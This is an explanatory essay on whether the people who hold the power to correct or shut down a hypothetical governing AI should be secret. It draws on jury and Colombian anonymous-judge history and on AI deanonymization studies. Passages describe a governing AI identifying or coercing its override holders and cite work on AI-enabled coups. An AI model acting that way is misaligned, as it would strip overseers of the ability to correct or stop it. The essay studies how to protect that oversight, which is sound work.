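# Secret or publicly known: the people empowered to correct a governing AI

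## What the override is, and what can be kept secret about its holders

A governing AI is an AI system that makes or carries out government decisions with little day-to-day human direction. No such system exists. The override is the power to correct, suspend or shut one down, and an override holder is a person whose consent counts towards using that power. If anyone ever builds a governing AI, somebody will have to decide who the holders are and whether to make their names public.

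Giving the override to one person would be risky, since that person might fall ill, panic or take a bribe. The usual remedy is a quorum, written k of n, in which k of the n holders must agree before the override works. For example, if any five members of a council of nine can shut down the governing AI, they can still do so when the other four are asleep, dead or corrupt.

If triggering the override takes k of its n holders, an attacker must win over k of them to trigger it, or n − k + 1 to block it, because that leaves only k − 1. With a quorum of five out of nine, both numbers are five. If the quorum rises to seven, triggering takes seven holders but blocking takes only three. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a higher quorum makes the override harder to abuse but easier to block.

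### Two ways for the council to fail

If the nine names are public, anyone with a stake in the AI's decisions can use targeted coercion, which means threatening or bribing particular holders because they are known to hold the power. The threats may extend to their children. The attacker could be a foreign state, a criminal group, a company that benefits from the AI's rulings, or the AI itself. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even an AI devoted to everyone's welfare, if it treated that goal as settled, would see little harm in capturing a few veto holders, because they are such a small share of everyone.

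If the names are secret, nobody can follow the holders home, but nobody outside can question, judge or punish their conduct either. A holder might sell a vote, use the override to settle a score, or stop paying attention. Neglect is easy to miss, because an override that has sat idle for ten years looks the same from outside whether the nine holders are vigilant or have lost interest. The worst danger is a conspiracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could seize power through exclusive access to AI, or through loyalties secretly built into it. Five hidden people with the only working override on a governing AI would be well placed to attempt something similar.

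Secrecy is also weaker against bribes than against threats, because it stops buyers from finding holders but doesn't stop a holder who wants to sell from finding a buyer. The likelihood of each failure for a given council can be partly calculated, since the odds of capturing five people depend on the odds of capturing one.

### Accountability without a name

People use "accountability" for almost any good quality in a government, so it is hard to say when secrecy destroys it. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain to the forum what they did and why. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences, from a fine to a ruined career. A later text, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*,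 gives these steps as the usual breakdown of accountability.

Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes any. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it.

Keeping the names of a nine-member council secret weakens some parts of accountability more than others. The council can still explain itself fairly well by publishing unsigned reasons for using the override or for leaving it alone. Questioning is less effective, because a parliament can send the council written questions but cannot find out that one member owns shares in the company the AI was about to fine. Outsiders can judge the council's decision but can hardly judge the people who made it. Individual members face no consequences, because no one can dismiss or prosecute them without knowing who they are.

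Secret holders can still be held to account if someone keeps a roster that links them to their real names. A court or committee with access to the roster can act as the forum, and can question and punish holders whom the public never sees. But the roster is also a new target. Whoever keeps it can leak it, sell it or hand it over under threat, which exposes all nine holders at once.

Without a list of the holders' names, the public can still hold the council to account, but only in blunt ways. Bovens lists four ways in which a forum can deal with an organisation whose inner workings it cannot make out. It can hold the organisation liable as a body, so a legislature could abolish the council or cut its powers. It can make the top official answer for everybody, so the minister who appointed the nine could resign. It can hold any member responsible for what the whole body did, or it can judge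 each member by his or her own part. The last is the fairest, but it is impossible when the names are secret. Collective blame remains workable, because a government can cancel all nine keys without knowing who holds them. Bovens thinks collective blame is morally crude, though sometimes appropriate for small collegial bodies such as cabinets. On the council, a holder who had voted against a corrupt use of the override would be removed along with the eight who had voted for it.

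*Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that an official has, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold the official to account. A secret holder of the override may still be scrupulous, but secrecy removes much of the mechanism, so the public has to trust that the holder is.

### Hidden what, for how long, and from whom

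The word "anonymous" covers several separate questions. The sociologist Gary Marx (1999) complained that nobody had yet specified the different dimensions of anonymity, and at least three of them matter for an override.

The secret can cover who holds the override power or, if the holders are publicly known, how each of them votes or when each serves. A secret vote undermines bribery because the briber can't check whether a holder who took the money voted as agreed. It does less against a threat to the whole council, because the attacker can see whether the override went through and punish all nine members. It also fails if the council publishes a count of nine to nothing, which reveals how everyone voted. To hide when each person serves, a secret draw could choose the nine on duty each month from a pool of 200 named people. An attacker would then have to capture about 111 of the 200 to expect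 to control five of the nine.

Secrecy can also be temporary. Delayed disclosure reveals the holders' names or votes after a fixed time. Holders know while they serve that they will eventually have to answer for their decisions, but anyone willing to wait for revenge also knows that the disclosure is coming.

The hardest question is from whom the holders' identities must be kept secret. In *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) define a person as anonymous to a particular attacker if that attacker cannot sufficiently identify the person within a group of possible people, called the anonymity set. The same holder can therefore be anonymous to a newspaper and known to a spy agency. Since attackers rarely forget what they learn, the set normally only shrinks.

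The names of the council of nine could be kept from the public, outside attackers, the other holders, the appointing authority or the AI. Each exclusion has its own drawback. If the nine know one another, a single captured member can identify the other eight. If they do not, they can hardly deliberate face to face, and nobody will notice if one of them starts behaving oddly. If the appointing authority knows the names, it can remove a bad holder but can also pressure a good one. Pfitzmann and Hansen describe a middle course, the "identity broker", a third party that checks the real identity behind a pseudonym and undertakes to reveal it only in defined circumstances. This is close to a roster with rules for disclosing the names, and they conclude that it allows accountability in spite of anonymity. A holder who signs every decision with the same pseudonym also builds up a record that outsiders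 can judge, although that record gives an attacker more information to use.

A holder's name may not be the most important thing to hide. *The Meaning of Anonymity in an Information Age* (Nissenbaum, 1999) argues that protecting anonymity means withholding whatever information lets someone "get at" a person. By that standard, a holder whose phone number has leaked is exposed even if their name is secret, while a famous holder on a guarded military base may be fairly safe. *Beyond the Concept of Anonymity* (2020) objects that this is too narrow, because having to stay out of reach can itself be a harm of being identified. A known holder who has to live behind guards is harmed in this way even if nobody ever reaches them.

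Juries, papal conclaves and intelligence services come out differently on these questions.

| | Name | How each member decided | Dates of service | How long the secrecy lasts | Who still knows the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous jury | Hidden | Deliberations private, but a unanimous verdict gives away every vote | Public | Varies by court | Court officials, sometimes the lawyers |
| Papal conclave | Public | Hidden | Public | No fixed end | Everyone |
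| Intelligence service | Hidden for most staff, usually public for the chief | Hidden | Usually hidden | Often decades | The service and some of its overseers |

When cardinals elect a pope in a conclave, their votes are secret but their names are public. If this secrecy protects the cardinals, that supports keeping votes secret but provides very little evidence about keeping identities secret.

### Why a capable AI might learn the names anyway

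The holders' identities would be harder to hide from the governing AI than from any other party. It might well run the payroll and the border records. Even without such access, AI systems have become good at identifying people from fragments of information.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the directly identifying details, and gave the rest to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users were not trying very hard to hide their identities, and Lermen and colleagues accept that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

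People can also be identified from their movements. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, simulated phone location data around the real homes and workplaces of 43 Swiss volunteers. Their agents named 18 correctly and one wrongly, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes each. The researchers checked manually and judged only 25 of the 43 identifiable. In a 2007 study that they cite as a precedent, Krumm named about 5% of 172 drivers. An override holder who travels to the same building every few months to test a key leaves this kind of location trail.

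A legal ban on trying to identify the holders might not help much. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) built 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people and redacted the direct identifiers. The five best model set-ups named 47% to 48% of the people. Even with named entities such as places and organisations also masked, at least one model got the right name for 85.3% of a sample drawn from the interviews that models could identify. Privacy instructions worked better, cutting accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it during its search. A governing AI may therefore know who the holders are even if it never mentions them. It might also identify them without setting out to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents sometimes link clues to a real person during a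 harmless task, without being asked to identify anyone.

These experiments mostly concern people with a visible life online, and well-trained holders would leave fewer traces. But a governing AI could have years to work and official records that no researcher had. The pool of candidates may also be small from the start, for example if the law reserved seats on the council for retired judges. Pfitzmann and Hansen point out that even a large anonymity set does not protect the "likely suspects" within it.

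Human attackers have already done this with cruder tools. In a 2018 case, a drug cartel hired a hacker in Mexico City, according to the *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), a review by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General of how the FBI guards against tracking through phones, cameras and other data. The hacker spotted an FBI official at the US embassy, obtained call and location data from the official's phone, and used the city's cameras to see who the official met. According to an FBI agent on the case, the cartel used the results to intimidate potential sources and witnesses and, in some instances, to kill them. The official was easy to find, and contact with the official exposed people who were hidden. Secret override holders would run the same risk every time they met a minister or a trainer whose name was public.

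### What a theory of legitimate AI authority requires

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sets out six requirements for any artificial system in a governing role and tests a hypothetical superintelligence with limited powers against them. A proposal must meet all six. The accountability requirement, taken from Bovens, is that the system's reasoning and actions must be open to view, it must justify its decisions to a suitable forum, and someone must be able to impose consequences. Another requirement, corrigibility, here means that the people under the system can correct it or shut it down. Rost wants a technical guarantee of this as well as a legal one. The power to do this must rest with "identifiable human institutions", and using it must not demand abilities that those institutions lack. The hypothetical arrangement also needs periodic reauthorisation.

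An institution can be identifiable while its members are not. A council set up by public statute, with a published quorum and nine secret members, would satisfy the wording, but it is less clear whether it would satisfy the purpose. Rost observes that a central bank can be opaque in its reasoning and still be acceptable, because legislators can question its governors and governments can replace them. By analogy, a strict forum that has the list of council members might make up for keeping their names from the public. But Rost also argues that when a system is far more capable than its overseers, openness, justification and consequences all weaken, since each relies on somebody being able to evaluate what the system does. The public would then depend heavily on the override holders' judgement, which is a reason to want to know more about them.

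Coercion is also a failure under this framework, because Rost considers a formal override insufficient if people lack the practical capacity to use it. A council with five terrified members lacks that capacity. The framework therefore gives grounds for rejecting both failures but not for ranking them.

Rost notes that no established literature directly addresses a governing role of this kind for a superintelligence. There is also little direct writing on whether the people who hold the override should be named. One online forum proposal, *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, would divide an AI's off switch among anonymous key holders. Most of the useful evidence concerns people who held other kinds of power and had human enemies.

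## Anonymous juries in American courts

A criminal jury resembles a council that can override a governing AI, because in each a few people share a power that someone rich or violent may badly want to influence. When a jury of twelve must be unanimous, a defendant can block a conviction by bribing or threatening a single juror.

Jurors normally identify themselves in open court during jury selection, according to *Juror identities will be protected at Luigi Mangione’s upcoming NYC trial* (Max, 2026). Since 1977, American judges have sometimes let them serve without giving their names.

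### What the courts hide, and from whom

"Anonymous jury" covers many arrangements. *A Jury of Your [Redacted]* (Mangat, 2018) sorts them by how much information the court withholds, from whom, for how long, and how much it releases afterwards. In the mildest kind, the court withholds only the jurors' names. In *United States v. Ross*, the court also withheld the jurors' addresses and employers, and their spouses' names and employers. Federal marshals escorted the jurors to court from a separate meeting place.

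Courts usually keep jurors' identifying information only from the public. Some judges also keep it from the defendant, and one gave the defence lawyer the names but forbade sharing them with the client. A few keep it from the lawyers too. In one of the writer E. Jean Carroll's defamation trials against Donald Trump, Judge Lewis Kaplan told the jurors that nobody would know their names, including the lawyers, the other jurors and Kaplan himself. He suggested that they call each other by assumed names, according to AlterNet's *E. Jean Carroll judge tells jurors to use assumed names*.

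Even then a roster exists, because the court has to pay the jurors. *Nameless Justice* (King, 1996) quotes a manual for judges, which advises that only the payroll clerk needs the list matching numbers to names and that the judge should record who has access to it. Rosters do leak. In a Florida trial of men accused of burning a Black tourist alive, the judge released the names of potential jurors only to the lawyers. The prosecutors then sent the list to more than 300 staff members and suggested that they ask their spouses and roommates about the people on it. The judge had to pick a new jury elsewhere.

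Courts may keep jurors' identities secret for seven days after the verdict, for six months, or indefinitely. King objects to delayed disclosure because she thinks it only postpones any retaliation.

### From the Barnes trial to a general test

The first fully anonymous jury sat in a Manhattan federal court in 1977, at the trial of Leroy "Nicky" Barnes, who ran the largest heroin network in Harlem, and fourteen co-defendants. An anonymous caller had threatened to have a government witness killed, and another potential witness had turned up dead just before the trial, though nobody had threatened the jurors. The prosecution asked the judge to isolate the jury from the outside world. He refused, but withheld the jurors' names, addresses, religions and ethnic backgrounds, even from the lawyers. The jury convicted Barnes and ten of the others.

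In *United States v. Barnes* (1979), an appeals court upheld the use of an anonymous jury. It found no law that gave the defence a general right to the jurors' details, and it reasoned that jurors who felt protected would be more impartial. Judge Meskill dissented, arguing that anonymity could not guarantee impartiality and that it weakened peremptory challenges, which let a lawyer reject a potential juror without giving a reason.

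Mangat recounts that Barnes got round the secrecy through a co-defendant named Fisher, who found out that an acquaintance was on the jury. Barnes and the others paid $75,000 for not-guilty votes, but Fisher double-crossed them by telling the juror to hold out for him alone. Mangat adds that the anonymity made the tampering harder to detect. A secret override council would have the same weakness, because hiding a member's name gives no protection against a briber who already knows the member, and it stops everyone else from noticing the connection.

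Judges in every federal circuit have since used anonymous juries, and the Supreme Court has never set rules for them. Most circuits apply a two-part test. The judge must have strong reason to believe that the jury needs protection, and must take reasonable precautions to limit the harm to the defendant. In deciding whether the jury needs protection, judges look at:

- the defendant's involvement in organised crime
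- membership of a group that could harm jurors
- past attempts to interfere with witnesses or the courts
- the prospect of a long sentence or heavy financial penalties
- publicity that could expose jurors to harassment

Mangat calls the fourth factor nonsensical, because federal crimes routinely carry long sentences. The first factor is awkward because the judge may have to decide before the trial that the defendant is a gangster, which is sometimes the question the jury must decide.

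Judges vary in how strictly they apply the test. A federal appeals court approved an anonymous jury in the corruption trial of Edwin Edwards, a former governor of Louisiana, although nobody feared violence. The trial judge had cited attempts to tamper with witnesses and bribe a judge, and reporters in a related trial had tracked down jurors in defiance of an anonymity order. But the same appeals court ruled in 1996 that a judge was wrong to hide the jurors' names in the trial of a police officer who had no such history and had attracted little publicity.

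In the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, the test depends on who is denied the jurors' names. If the names are withheld from the defendant, the usual test applies. If they are withheld only from the public, the court calls the jury "confidential" and starts from a presumption that court records should be open. The First Circuit, in New England, requires exceptional circumstances, such as a credible threat of jury tampering. The personal preferences of the judge or jurors are not enough, according to *Juror identities, questionnaires and other records*, a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

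An override council could not easily copy this case-by-case approach. A court can wait for evidence of danger because each trial starts with new jurors whose names nobody has published. A council would have to decide whether to keep its members' names secret before any threat appeared, since it could not make them secret again once they were known.

### When the threat comes from everybody

In 1977 the danger to jurors came from the defendant and perhaps his associates. "But now it's everybody," the law professor Jayne Ressler says in *A Brooklyn murder case tests new anonymous jury law*. Georgia officials normally publish the names of grand jurors, who decide whether to bring charges. *Juror Privacy via Anonymity* (Ressler, 2024) reports that after a Georgia grand jury indicted Trump for election fraud, its members' names, photographs and addresses appeared on several websites, and one commenter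 recommended shooting them. Ressler wants anonymity to be the default in most criminal and civil trials.

New York's law on anonymous juries has changed considerably. In 2017 a state appeals court ordered a new trial for four reputed gang members because the judge had hidden the jurors' names, which state law did not then allow. The Brooklyn case tests a newer law. In August 2026 Justice Gregory Carro ordered an anonymous jury for the state trial of Luigi Mangione, who had pleaded not guilty to murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. Carro kept the names from the public but gave them to both sides.

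Carro was concerned less about Mangione himself than about people who called themselves his supporters. They had made hostile statements outside the courthouse and announced that they would try to speak to prospective jurors, according to KSYL's *Luigi Mangione jury to be anonymous due to risk of harassment, intimidation* (2026). The defence objected that the prosecution had not shown any actual threat to the jury. Carro answered that people connected with the case had already been threatened and harassed, which made the risk to jurors realistic.

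In Connecticut, a murder defendant complained that the judge had invented a procedure to seat an anonymous jury. In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court declined to step in at once but agreed to hear the matter quickly, according to Law360's *Conn. Murder Defendant Loses Bid To Halt Anonymous Jury*.

A Massachusetts court failed to keep its jurors' identities secret. Lindsay Clancy, who admitted strangling her three children, pleaded not guilty, and her lawyer argued that she was insane at the time. Her trial ended without a verdict on September 4, 2026, with eleven of the twelve jurors in favour of finding her not criminally responsible. Ten days later, Judge William Sullivan sealed the jury list indefinitely. Fredly (2026) reports in *Judge in Lindsay Clancy Trial Orders Jurors’ Identities to Be Sealed Indefinitely* that by then other sources had revealed some jurors' identities and personal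 information, and one person faced charges of secretly recording jurors as they left the courthouse. The governor of Florida offered the lone holdout asylum in his state.

When the public learns that a jury split eleven to one, it directs all its anger at the lone holdout, even before anyone knows the juror's name. Holdouts on an override council would be in a similar position if the council fell one vote short of its quorum and published the count.

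Finding a juror can also take very little skill. In the 1990s, a court promised anonymity to the jurors who tried members of the Branch Davidians, a religious sect in Texas. King reports that a supporter of an activist group followed them to a secret car park and noted their licence plates, and that the group then mailed each juror a pamphlet about the right to acquit against the law.

### Do people decide differently when nobody knows their names?

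Juries deliberate in secret, so lawmakers have often designed trials around untested intuitions about how jurors think. MacCoun's *Experimental Research on Jury Decision-Making* (1989) recommends experiments with mock juries instead. D. Lynn Hazelwood and John Brigham published the best-known experiment on anonymity, *The Effects of Juror Anonymity on Jury Verdicts*, in 1998. Mangat reports that their anonymous jurors returned "approximately 15% more guilty verdicts" than non-anonymous jurors.

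That wording is ambiguous. If the named jurors convicted 40% of the time, for example, an increase of 15 percentage points would bring the rate to 55%, but a relative increase of 15% would bring it only to 46%. Mangat's article does not give the two conviction rates or the number of participants, so it is better evidence that anonymity raised convictions than of the size of the increase.

In real trials, judges usually tell anonymous jurors that the secrecy is to prevent harassment by the press, so that they won't think the defendant is dangerous. Hazelwood and Brigham also tested this remedy, telling some anonymous jurors that the secrecy was to prevent outside harassment and others that it was for their safety. Which explanation the jurors heard made no significant difference to the verdicts.

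Mock trials can isolate the effect of anonymity because an experimenter can give the same evidence to named and anonymous jurors. Any difference in verdicts beyond chance must then come from the anonymity. In real courts, judges mostly order anonymity for defendants who look dangerous, and juries might convict more of those defendants anyway, so comparing verdicts can't isolate the effect.

But participants in a mock trial know that nobody will go to prison and that no gang will come looking for them. Since the main argument for anonymity is that it relieves fear, an experiment without fear may detect the harms of anonymity and miss much of the benefit. A higher conviction rate also does not show that the verdicts were worse, because if frightened jurors acquit guilty people, a real anonymous jury ought to convict more often.

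Mangat suspects deindividuation, a loss of self-awareness in groups that can lead people to make less effort and go along with the majority. It would also affect how holders used the override, but the effect is hard to predict. Holders who felt less responsible might shut down a governing AI too readily, or they might not bother to study the evidence that it needed shutting down. A guilty verdict is only roughly comparable to either mistake.

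### King's case for hiding every juror's name

Two years before that experiment, King had argued for giving jurors numbers instead of names in every criminal trial, at least in cities. Under her proposal, the court would release a juror's name to the lawyers only if they showed that it would probably lead to evidence good enough to overturn the verdict or disqualify the juror. The press would need permission from the juror or the court.

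Her first reason for anonymity is that jurors are afraid. After Dan White's trial for killing the mayor of San Francisco, some jurors received death threats. One slept with an axe and another bought a gun. In Florida, the no-show rate for jury duty doubled after reports that an angry kidnapping victim had sent jurors threatening letters. Two Los Angeles judges offered anonymity to anyone who wanted it, and in a year only six or seven of the 2,800 people called to one courthouse chose to be named.

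King admits that jurors' fears may well exceed the real danger, and some of her evidence is weak, such as a poll of *Glamour* magazine readers. Anonymity doesn't always remove the fear. In a Detroit trial of police officers for murder, seven of 26 jurors said they had worried about their safety even though the court had withheld their names.

She also expects jurors to be franker during voir dire, the questioning that lawyers and judges use to find biased jurors. Researchers interviewed 190 people who had served in serious criminal trials and found that about a quarter had failed to disclose that they or a relative had been a victim of crime. Some may have misunderstood the question, but the researchers thought embarrassment was another likely cause. Jurors have less reason to be embarrassed when they are identified only by number.

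King cites psychological experiments in which people who expected to justify their decisions often noticed more detail and revised their first impressions more readily, which seems to favour named jurors. But she adds that public accountability can also make people pass the decision to someone else, give too much weight to worst-case scenarios and move towards what they think their audience wants. Anonymous jurors still have to defend their views to each other, which may be enough to keep them careful. These findings are relevant to override holders because passing the decision to someone else could be disastrous in their case.

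#### Objections and replies

Jurors who are identified by number may wonder what the defendant did to make it necessary, which undermines the presumption of innocence. Wertheim (1986), in *Anonymous Juries*, doubts that this objection describes jurors' psychology correctly. King's answer to the objection is to give every juror a number. She borrows a comparison from a defence lawyer appealing against an anonymity order, who said that airport metal detectors alarm nobody because every passenger goes through them. Routine anonymity would remove the hint that a particular defendant is dangerous, but it would not restore any sense of responsibility that jurors lose when nobody knows who they are.

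Another complaint is that trials should be open. Phoenix New Times' *Identity Crisis* reports that the head of a public defence office and a veteran prosecutor in Arizona both opposed automatic anonymity. The prosecutor wanted openness unless someone proved a compelling need for secrecy. King replies that a name tells the public almost nothing about whether a juror is fair. She imagines a Juror Number 92 whose name is secret but whose age, politics, neighbourhood, employer of 35 years, father's workplace and favourite magazine are public.

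In 1996, it was reasonable for a court to publish details about anonymous jurors while withholding their names. This looks worse now that AI agents can identify people from such details, as Lermen and colleagues showed. Publishing as much about Juror Number 92 today would be almost equivalent to publishing his name. Mangat's alternative is to make anonymous jurors explain their verdict in writing, so that the public can examine their reasoning without needing personal details about them. An override council could likewise publish unsigned reasons for its decisions.

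The hardest objection for King is that anonymity hides bias and corruption. She replies that lawyers can learn more from a long questionnaire than from a name, and courts have used questionnaires of 50 pages or more. But questionnaires depend on honest answers, and newspaper readers have sometimes recognised a published name and reported that the juror had lied. Under King's proposal, a lawyer can get a juror's name only with evidence of misconduct, which may be impossible to find without the name. She accepts that defendants would have to rely on independent sources or on jurors who come forward, and notes that many courts already restrict lawyers from questioning jurors after a verdict.

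King mentions a juror who lied to get onto a mob boss's anonymous jury and then took bribes from him. She thinks such cases must be rare, because perjury carries penalties and courts in large communities pick jurors at random. Her case for anonymity therefore depends on these other features of the jury system.

### What protects the public instead of a name

King does not extend her argument to everyone with public power. She writes that judges, legislators and prosecutors should answer to the community, but that jurors are different because the state compels them to serve and asks them to do one isolated task. An override holder who accepted the post and kept it for years would be more like a judge. Colombia and Peru have both tried hiding the identities of judges.

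Random selection makes it hard to pack a jury with friends or bribe its members in advance. Somebody still has to check that the draw was fair, which can require names. In April 2026 a federal judge in Buffalo gave the defendant in a mass-shooting case limited access to jurors' names, addresses and dates of birth so that he could challenge the jury's composition (Mealey's, *N.Y. Federal Judge Permits Juror PII Disclosure In Mass Shooting Trial*, 2026). A council of members appointed for their expertise would lack the protection of random selection. It could regain some of that protection by drawing lots among qualified people, perhaps cryptographically, but the pool would be far smaller than a city's population.

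Questioning jurors before they serve is easier to copy. A committee could interview candidates in private and check their finances more thoroughly than any court checks a juror's. But it would probably lack two opposing sides, each with a strong reason to expose bias that favors the other.

Jurors serve for a single case, so they can't build up power or trade one decision for another, and an attacker usually has only weeks or months to find them. If members of a standing council held the override for ten years, an attacker would have ten years to find them, and they would have time to form a faction.

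Anonymous jurors also work under a publicly named judge. The judge decides what evidence they hear, can replace a juror who misbehaves, and can throw out a conviction that the evidence does not support. A secret council would have no such overseer unless the law created one.

Finally, a convicted defendant can appeal, but an acquittal in the United States is final, even if the jury got it wrong. The override would have a similar gap. A court could later order a governing AI switched back on if a council of nine had shut it down for corrupt reasons, but no ruling could undo what the AI did while five bribed holders refused to shut it down.

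## Colombia's anonymous judges: did secrecy protect them?

King would have hidden every juror's name but left judges' names public. In the 1980s the names of Colombia's judges were public, and drug traffickers, paramilitaries, guerrillas and soldiers were killing them. During the 1990s the country hid the identities of the judges who tried its most dangerous cases. If hiding people's identities protects them from targeted coercion anywhere, it should have done so there.

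### The killings

*Justice for Justice* (Bonilla Pardo, 1992) counted 515 cases of violence against Colombian judges and lawyers from 1979 to 1991, including 278 killings, 51 attempted killings and 124 death threats. Many more threats went unreported. Some news reports later gave 278 as the number of judges killed, but that figure includes lawyers. The violence was clearly linked to the victim's work in only 53% of the 515 cases.

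*Concealing Justices or Concealing Injustice* (Pahl, 1993) reports that about 1,600 of Colombia's roughly 4,500 judges had received threats against themselves or their families. Researchers identified a likely culprit in 240 of the cases of violence, blaming paramilitary groups for 80, drug traffickers for 58, state agents for 48 and guerrillas for 32. Some of the danger therefore came from the state, which would also have to keep the judges' names secret.

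The worst single attack came in November 1985, when the guerrilla group M-19 seized the Palace of Justice in Bogotá, where the Supreme Court sat, and the army and police stormed the building. Cumaraswamy (1998), in *Report on the mission of the Special Rapporteur to Colombia*, puts the death toll at 91, including the court's president and nine other justices. Hiding the justices' names would not have saved them, because the guerrillas only needed to know where they worked.

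The Christian Science Monitor's *'Faceless' Justice in Drug War Faces Scrutiny in Colombia* reports that 48 judges, prosecutors and lawyers were killed in 1989 alone. After a massacre of judicial officials that January, an official persuading judges to stay in their posts told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the hard part was replacing them. In August, Judge Carlos Valencia García confirmed that Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín drug cartel, should stand trial for the murder of the newspaper editor Guillermo Cano. Gunmen shot Valencia dead in the street hours later.

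According to a history of the murdered judges from the Tribunal de Medellín, the city's high court, the cartel spent twelve months offering bribes to Álvaro Medina Ochoa, a judge who had ordered Escobar's arrest, and then began threatening him. He was murdered in April 1985, and his replacement was murdered the following year. Tulio Manuel Castro Gil, another judge investigating Escobar, had state bodyguards but sent them away because he had to pay for their food and transport himself and couldn't afford it. Gunmen killed him in 1985. Better-funded guards might have helped him even without secrecy.

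### Trials by number

In 1987 the government used emergency powers to issue Decree 1631, which set up Public Order Courts for crimes such as terrorism and rebellion. Cumaraswamy, who examined the courts as the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, traces the secrecy to this decree, but the Medellín history dates the anonymous judges to January 1991. Colombia made the courts permanent that year and later renamed them regional courts. They sat in six regions, with a national court above them.

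A prosecutor, who was also anonymous, decided whether a case went to a regional court, and could order arrests and keep witnesses' names secret. When the judge questioned a defendant, a one-way mirror stood between them and a machine distorted the judge's voice. Some trials took place entirely on paper. Witnesses put fingerprints on their statements instead of signatures, and the judge signed the ruling with a number.

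Pahl counted 82 of these judges, 49 for trials and 33 for investigations. Each court had a chief of security, and armed escorts took the judges to and from work. In the Medellín history, the magistrate Daissy Orozco recalls being almost completely cut off from family and colleagues, with police outside her ninth-floor home day and night. The guards had to know whom they were guarding, so the secrecy was incomplete. Because the judges had both guards and secrecy, it is hard to say which kept a judge alive.

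The secrecy spread well beyond the cases that had justified it. *Colombian Judges Fear Vendettas* (Associated Press, 1999) reported that by the late 1990s the regional courts had about 30,000 cases, some for simple possession of illegal weapons. Cumaraswamy heard of someone charged with terrorism for blocking traffic. Ernesto Carrazco, the national director of public prosecutors, defended the system but told the Monitor that about 80% of its cases did not need anonymous judges and witnesses.

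### Did fewer judges die?

Carrazco argued that anonymity made judges much harder to reach, even if it could not protect them completely. In 1999 Alfonso Gómez, the chief prosecutor, said nobody had murdered an anonymous judge since 1991.

Whether secrecy protected Colombia's anonymous judges depends on who counts as a judge. Myrian Rocío Vélez was an anonymous judge in Medellín for about a year and became an anonymous prosecutor in July 1992. She had taken over the Cano case and just finished preparing charges against Escobar. On the morning of September 18, about fifteen men with submachine guns blocked her car and killed her, her driver and two bodyguards. She was the third judge to die while working on the case, according to Reuters' *Judge Who Sentenced a Drug Baron on Murder Charges Is Killed* (1992).

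Vélez had received anonymous death threats ever since she joined the unit investigating Escobar, and had turned down an armoured car and five more guards. A colleague complained to the magazine *Semana* that the people they were prosecuting knew their names, even though the public did not. If that was generally true, Colombia had given up the accountability that comes with publicly known names and was getting little protection in return.

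Still, Gómez's figure of zero, or one if Vélez counts, looks mildly encouraging if everything else stayed the same. Bonilla Pardo's total of 278 killings over thirteen years comes to about 21 a year. If all the victims had been among the country's 4,500 judges, a group of 82 at average risk would have lost about three members in eight years. That estimate should be lower because many of the victims were lawyers, but higher because the secret judges had the most dangerous cases.

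But traffickers also lost their main reason for killing judges in 1991, the year the judges became anonymous. Nagle (2000), in *Columbia's Faceless Justice*, explains that they had attacked the courts to make the government cancel its extradition agreements with the United States, and the new constitution banned the extradition of Colombians. Escobar also surrendered that year, although he escaped in July 1992, two months before Vélez died. Pahl thinks the extradition ban and the inclusion of left-wing groups in the new constitution did as much as the secret courts to reduce the violence.

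Carlos Rodríguez Mejía, a human rights lawyer, told the Monitor that "everyone knows who the judges are." He pointed out that murders of judges peaked in 1989 and 1990 and fell sharply after Escobar died in 1993, and he thought the secrecy had nothing to do with the decline. Escobar's death can't be the whole explanation, because a study by the Andean Commission of Jurists, published in 1992 and cited by Pahl, found that threats against judges had already fallen by 80% while he was still alive. The extradition ban or the secrecy could explain that earlier fall.

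Nobody had the data for the best test of whether secrecy protected judges, which would compare secret judges with named judges who had equally dangerous cases. Cumaraswamy could not find a reliable source even for the status of the regional courts' cases, and concluded that it was impossible to assess what the courts had achieved. Colombia was still a deadly place to practise law in 1996. By his figures, half of the 26 jurists killed for their work worldwide that year were Colombian.

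Supporters also pointed to the conviction rate, which rose from an estimated 10% in ordinary courts to 70% in the secret ones. Less fearful judges might well convict more often, but defendants in the secret courts also had no right to a bail hearing, and at first their lawyers could not question anonymous witnesses. Pahl argues that any government can raise its conviction rate by removing defendants' rights, so the higher rate is weak evidence that the judges felt safe.

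Carrazco's argument about cost probably holds for some attackers but not others. A hired gunman with a grudge might give up if he had no name to start from. The Medellín cartel had money, informants and time, and could apparently find whoever it wanted. A governing AI, or a foreign state that wanted to control it, would be more like the cartel than the gunman.

### Judge no. 103

One story seems to show secrecy failing completely. Robin Kirk of Human Rights Watch told the Monitor that anonymous judge no. 103 fled Colombia in August 1991 after trying to investigate a massacre of farmers in the Urabá region. Killers then murdered her father and the judge who took over her case.

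The murders almost certainly happened, but the date looks wrong. In September 1988, Judge Marta Lucía González ordered the arrest of three members of the armed forces, two alleged drug bosses and a mayor over a massacre of banana workers in Urabá. She left the country days later after receiving death threats, according to a report from the period that Amnesty International (2021) has put online. Gunmen killed her father, a former governor, in May 1989. Her successor, María Elena Díaz, confirmed the arrest orders and was murdered the same year.

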